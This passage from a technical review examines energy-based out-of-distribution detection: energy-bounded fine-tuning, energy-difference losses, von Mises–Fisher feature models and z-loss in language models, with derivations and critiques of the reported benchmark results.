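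The choice of outliers may matter a great deal. Against CIFAR-100, energy-bounded fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.94 with Tiny Images as the outliers in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but only 0.77 with OpenImages. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were drawn from Tiny Images, so its outliers were probably much closer to the test images. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as how the training images were altered.

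Fine-tuning with OpenImages lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 73.5% on CIFAR-100. The proof that the two losses need not compete assumes a network that can produce the ideal logits for every input, so this drop does not contradict it. A real network has to minimize both losses with shared weights, and ten passes may not be enough to find a good solution.

### Losses that use only energy differences

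Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin m on the difference between two energies:

max(0, E(x_in) − E(x_out) + m).

"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" describes a loss with a single margin between the energies of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. The differences between these energies stabilized during training, but the energies themselves did not. This is expected because adding the same constant to every energy leaves the loss unchanged. Such a shift doesn't affect how inputs are ranked, but a detection threshold would have to be adjusted to match it. The paper uses a separate margin for each group instead because this made training more stable.

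*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives a different reason to use energy differences. Log Z is the same for all inputs to a fixed network, but it changes as the network trains, so lowering the energy of a training image does not necessarily raise its log p(x). The paper also plots large fluctuations in Z during fine-tuning. It calculates Z by summing over the benchmark images instead of integrating over all possible images, but the argument holds without this plot.

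The proposed loss takes pairs of images. One is an ordinary training image, and the other is an altered copy x_alt of a different training image, for instance rotated, blurred or cut into rearranged pieces. With σ the logistic function, which turns any real number into a probability, the loss is

−log σ((E(x_alt) − E(x_in)) / β).

(The printed formula lacks the minus sign.) Log Z cancels from the difference, which according to the paper makes the method a rigorous way to maximise likelihood.

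A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that the optimum is still a comparison between two densities. The loss is the one we would use to train a model to pick out the unaltered image from a pair a and b. The correct odds that it is a are

[p_in(a) / p_alt(a)] ÷ [p_in(b) / p_alt(b)].

The loss is lowest when (L(a) − L(b)) / β is the logarithm of these odds, so

L(x) = β log [p_in(x) / p_alt(x)] + constant.

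This would give the density of training images only if β were 1 and the altered images were spread evenly over input space. Cancelling Z removes an unknown constant, but L(x) still measures the data relative to the altered images.

Both separate margins and the difference loss lowered the average FPR95. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 48.2% with the ordinary energy to 15.6% with separate margins and 15.3% with the difference loss. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 56.3% to 49.8% and 39.3%, respectively. But when the CIFAR-100 network had to detect photographs from CIFAR-10, the difference loss raised FPR95 from 59.2% to 69.9%, so learning to reject distorted images does not ensure that a network will reject undistorted images of new objects.

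### Features of fixed length

Burapacheep and Li need no outliers. They scale each image's feature vector to length 1, so that all features lie on a sphere, and call the result z. Each class has a direction μ_k, also of length 1. They assume that the features of a class follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere:

p(z | k) = A exp(κ μ_k · z).

The number κ controls how tightly the features cluster around μ_k, and A makes the density integrate to one. Both are the same for every class. With K equally common classes,

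p(z) = (A/K) Σ_k exp(κ μ_k · z).

Now use κ μ_k · z as the logit for class k. The sum is then exp(L(x)), so

log p(z) = L(x) + log(A/K).

The last term is the same for every image, so ranking by L(x) is the same as ranking by the density of the features. Unlike the original one-line argument, this derivation shows what distribution the data would need to have for the claim to hold.

On ImageNet, the new score's FPR95 averaged 15.27% on far-OOD datasets and was 48.15% on NINCO, compared with 38.39% and 60.58% for the ordinary energy. But the energy used a standard pretrained ResNet-50, while the new score used one pretrained with a contrastive loss and then fine-tuned for 100 passes. On another contrastively trained ResNet-50, the distance to the nearest training features had an FPR95 of 21.87%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the network and not from the density interpretation.

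The improvement was also uneven on CIFAR-100. Average FPR95 fell from 59.12% to 44.51% on far-OOD datasets but rose from 59.31% to 61.83% on near-OOD ones.

### Whether the features have the assumed distribution

Cross-entropy still trains only the probability of the label given z. If all the class densities share a factor q(z), that factor does not affect this probability, as in the Gaussian example, and L(x) would lack the term log q(z).

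Fixing the lengths doesn't remove every common shift. For example, with κ = 4, two classes in the plane can have directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). The feature vector (1, 0) then has logits of 2 and 2, giving L(x) = 2.69, while (−1, 0) has logits of −2 and −2, giving L(x) = −1.31. Reflecting the class directions to (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) preserves their lengths and all the class probabilities, but swaps the two values of L(x).

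Burapacheep and Li resolve this ambiguity on CIFAR-100 by setting each class direction from a running average of that class's features. The directions then point to where the data lie. This gives information about the distribution of z that cross-entropy does not provide.

The assumed spread is harder to defend. The CIFAR networks were trained with κ = 10. If z has 512 dimensions, as is usual for the 34-layer network in these experiments, a von Mises–Fisher distribution with this κ is almost uniform over the sphere. The average cosine between a feature vector and its class direction is then about 10/512, or 0.02, which gives the true class an average logit of about 0.2.

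The logits of the other 99 classes would typically vary by about ±0.44 if their class directions were at right angles to it. No classifier could do well on such features, but the trained features supported 74.3% accuracy, so they must be clustered far more tightly than the formula for p(z) assumes.

L(x) can still rank images well. It is high for features close to some class direction. If every class is equally compact, the true density of the features will probably be high there too. But if one class is much more spread out than another, the same value of L(x) can correspond to very different densities.

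The test-time setting also departs from the derivation. The equation for log p(z) requires the same κ in training and scoring, but Burapacheep and Li chose κ = 20 for scoring by checking how well the score separated clean images from noisy ones. They report that the best value roughly matches the one used in training.

Even with the right distribution, p(z) would be the density of the features, not of the images.

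### Pushing the log-sum-exp towards zero

The developers of some language models add a penalty known as z-loss, which makes the objective

L(x) − f_y(x) + c L(x)²

for some small c. Here x is the preceding text and the classes are the possible next tokens. The "z" refers to the denominator of the softmax, whose logarithm is L(x). The purpose is to stop the logits from drifting together, as they can under Adam, and causing rounding errors. It has nothing to do with density.

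The derivative of this loss with respect to logit k is

p_k − y_k + 2c L(x) p_k.

The cross-entropy part of the gradient sums to zero over the classes, but the penalty's part sums to 2c L(x). The penalty therefore pushes the logits down overall when L(x) is positive and up when it is negative. With c = 0.0001 and L(x) = 20, the sum is only 0.004, but adding the same constant to every logit leaves cross-entropy unchanged, so even a weak push can have a large effect over many steps.

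At the optimum, the objective fixes L(x) at zero for every input in the training distribution. The network is then self-normalised, a condition that another reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues thought the energy score needed. The energy is therefore the same for a common phrase and a rare one.

That reviewer also suggested that the squared penalties in energy-bounded fine-tuning might have a self-normalising effect. The penalties do limit the energy, but they pull it towards a different value for each kind of image. All the score's information about p comes from the gap between the margins. If both margins were zero, Theorem 3 would give L(x) = 0 for every input with p between 0 and 1, so the score would be useless.

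In real models trained with z-loss, L(x) will not reach exactly zero, and the penalty does not apply to text outside the training distribution. L(x) could therefore be well away from zero on unfamiliar text. But the objective does not determine whether it would be above or below zero, so a detector that treats text with high L(x) as familiar could accept text it should reject.
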